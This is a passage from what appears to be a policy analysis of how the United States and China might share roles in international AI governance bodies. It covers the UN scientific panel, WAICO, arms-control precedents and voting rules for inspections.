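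Both resolutions were easy to support because they are not binding, leave out military AI and set no limit on frontier models. China's text calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which Beijing could read as a criticism of chip controls. Washington could co-sponsor it because the phrase did not oblige anyone to sell chips. The same wording in a treaty would probably have led to a long argument.

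The UN General Assembly's *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025) set the terms for a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. It has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The experts summarise the evidence on AI but may not tell governments what to do. The Dialogue lets governments and others discuss policy but cannot bind them. Both deal only with civilian AI. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, describes separate UN talks on military uses.

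China supports this work and says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025, but a month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

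That vote suggests Washington objected to more than sharing a role with China. The panel's rules give Americans and Chinese the same maximum number of seats, and its experts have no authority over anyone. Washington might therefore accept a bilateral body more readily than a UN one with the same powers.

WAICO could also give China more influence at the UN. Magliveras doubts that the UN could exclude WAICO from its deliberations if the organisation had produced binding rules. China would then arrive with a text that dozens of countries had already accepted, and the United States would be asking for changes to it.

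### Prestige and control

The roles that negotiators can offer a rival differ a good deal in how visible they are and how much power they carry.

| Role | What a leader can show the public | What the state controls | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host city | A headquarters, flags and summits | Little beyond visas and practical arrangements | WAICO in Shanghai |
| Joint chair | Equal rank with the rival | The agenda and often the first draft | The UN panel's two co-chairs |
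| Rotating secretariat | A national in charge every other year | Daily work, and who sees reports first | Argentina and Brazil's ABACC |
| Veto | Proof that nobody can overrule the country | Whether a decision happens at all | The UN Security Council |
| Authorship of standards | Not much, since few people read standards | What counts as compliance, for everyone | WAICO's planned work on technical standards |

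Austria hosts the IAEA in Vienna but has no special say over inspections in Iran, so a headquarters is a fairly safe thing to give a rival that wants recognition. Letting a rival write a technical standard is risky. If Chinese engineers drafted the rule for counting a training run's FLOP and left out the computing used to generate training data, a company could do much of its work outside the cap, and few Americans would notice.

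Giving China prestige without control would lower P, the political cost of compliance, and leave S, the security benefit, unchanged. But Beijing might recognize that the role was only honorary. Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who objected to China being "folded passively" into American rules, was asking for a say in what those rules contain. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, similarly calls for China to have a fairer voice in shaping AI governance, and accuses Washington of seeking rules that lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. A headquarters in Shanghai would not meet either demand if Americans wrote every rule.

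### Do governments obey rules they helped to write?

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people cooperate more under a rule they chose themselves. In a 2010 experiment, Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had participants play a game in which each could gain by cheating a partner who cooperated. Some groups faced a fine for cheating because they had voted for it, and others because a computer had imposed it. The fine increased cooperation more in the groups that had voted for it, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that more cooperative people vote for fines. But this result from laboratory volunteers may not apply to governments, partly because the officials who write a rule may have left office by the time it works against their country's interests.

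Treaties are harder to learn from because governments choose what to put in them. In a 1996 article, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states usually comply with treaties because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. A government that drafts the rules has an even better chance of keeping the requirements low. If it then obeys a rule it wrote, it may do so out of pride of authorship or because the rule was easy to follow.

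Shared authorship can weaken a text, as happened with the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention. The convention contains binding commitments, but its negotiators made trade-offs to reach consensus, according to GPPi, a Berlin think tank. American officials took part in the talks, and the final text lets each country choose how to apply the duties to private companies, as Washington had wanted. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

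Helping to write an agreement doesn't guarantee that a state will abide by it. China helped negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and ratified it in 1996, but declared a 2016 arbitration ruling against China null and void. The United States was the first country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the Senate rejected the treaty three years later. In both cases, the negotiators could not bind later decision-makers.

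### Why China joined arms control bodies

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist, gives the best-known account of what membership did to China in *Social States* (2008), which covers the years from 1980 to 2000. China had long dismissed arms control as a way for the superpowers to protect their lead. Then it joined one arms control body after another, including some whose rules restricted it. Johnston thinks that material interest explains only part of this, and describes three ways in which taking part can change what a state does:

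- Newcomers to a group copy its procedures because they are unsure how to behave (mimicking).
- Officials come to believe the arguments they hear (persuasion).
- A state wants the group's approval and fears its disapproval, whether or not anyone has changed its mind (social influence).

China's first important seat was at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union had jointly chaired the conference's predecessors, which helped keep France and China away. In 1978 the UN's members agreed to replace the two permanent chairs with a rotating one, and China took its seat in 1980. The change removed an obvious humiliation, but it was probably not decisive, because China was opening up to the world in many other ways at the time.

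Membership also required China to train diplomats and scientists who could argue about seismometers and treaty articles, and in 1997 its foreign ministry set up a separate arms control department. These officials had professional reasons to want China to take part. An AI agreement that gave China a permanent share of a secretariat might in time create a similar group of people in Beijing whose careers depended on the agreement lasting.

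Johnston's evidence for persuasion comes mostly from the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue in Asia. Chinese officials arrived in 1994 suspecting that other countries would use it against them. Three years later, China was co-chairing one of the Forum's working groups with the Philippines, although the two countries disputed reefs in the South China Sea. Johnston found that Chinese officials who worked on the Forum began to defend this kind of security cooperation inside their own government. However, the Forum required very little of China, and China's territorial disputes have since got worse.

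The test ban was a harder case because it would keep China's knowledge of warheads far behind that of the United States. By 1996 China had carried out 45 nuclear tests, and the United States more than a thousand. China signed anyway. Johnston argues that no reward or threat was large enough to outweigh this loss, and that China's leaders did not want to look like the great power that wrecked a popular treaty. This social influence depended on a large audience, including the developing countries whose good opinion Beijing cared about.

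The rival explanation is that China signed out of self-interest. It kept testing new warheads until July 1996, less than two months before the treaty opened for signature, so it may have stopped when it had most of what it needed. A ban would also have made it harder for India to test. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because China and the United States haven't ratified it. In 2026 American officials accused China of a secret test in 2020, which Beijing denied.

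Both explanations seem partly right. Material interest explains the timing better, but a government that cared only about warheads could have stayed outside the treaty, as India did. If Johnston is right, China would probably be more likely to accept a limit on AI in front of a large, friendly audience than in private talks with Americans. WAICO's members would be such an audience, but they would first have to want the limit, and so far they have mostly demanded access to AI.

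Neither explanation depends much on who wrote the rules. China joined the NPT in 1992, more than twenty years after other governments had written it, and the treaty gave China the privileged status of a nuclear-weapon state. That status may have mattered more to Beijing than a role in drafting the treaty.

### Using a role to block enforcement

A state with a role in an international body can use that role to protect itself. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and it has not negotiated a treaty since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which American officials had accused of supplying Russia with weapons. China or the United States could do something similar to an AI inspectorate.

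In the original example of the acceptance rule, if a veto cut P from 5 to 2, the government would accept only if the veto reduced the security benefit by less than 1.

How easily states can block an inspection depends on whether a council has to vote to start it or to stop it. Under the test ban treaty, 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must approve an inspection. China had bargained for that number over a simple majority of 26. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council, or 31 of 41 members, votes against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. China ratified this convention in 1997, so it evidently doesn't insist on being able to block inspections in every agreement, though no one has tested this.

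AI negotiators could copy the chemical weapons rule. China and the United States would both sit on the council, take turns chairing it and help write its standards, but neither could stop an inspection without persuading most of the other members. By contrast, MIRI's draft treaty requires the two countries to agree on every decision. Another draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*, comes closer to the chemical weapons model. It reserves seats on a 15-member council for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the 15-member council approves challenge inspections. If a simple majority were enough for approval, an accused country with a seat would need at least seven other members to withhold their votes to block an inspection.

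A Chinese leader who gave up the veto would have to explain at home why a council that includes American allies could send inspectors to Shenzhen. Barring the accused country from voting would help, because the United States would also lose its vote in a case about a site in Texas.

### What a shared role would cost an American president

The United States would also have to share the work of writing rules, but in May 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Washington planned to build American practices and values into AI models and then spread them worldwide. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, takes this as a sign that the United States wants to lead in setting global norms. A president who then gave China half the seats on a standards body would look as if he had retreated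 from that plan.

The United States and China could trade roles, as they did with the 2024 UN resolutions. An American could chair the group on testing models while a Chinese official chaired the group on reporting incidents, and the two could swap every year. The US president could then tell Congress what he got in return. But the 2024 exchange involved no limits on AI, and it took place under Biden, who was more comfortable with the UN than Trump is.

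Negotiators could also choose less conspicuous roles for China. A headquarters in Shanghai would give the American president's opponents an easy line of attack, while a Chinese co-author on a technical standard would probably attract little notice outside specialist circles in either country. The drawback is that the roles that would help Xi most with his public are also the hardest for an American president to defend. The less conspicuous roles also carry more control over what the limit means in practice. Putting the headquarters in a third country, with a chair that alternates between China and the United States, would give both leaders something visible without making either look subordinate to the other.
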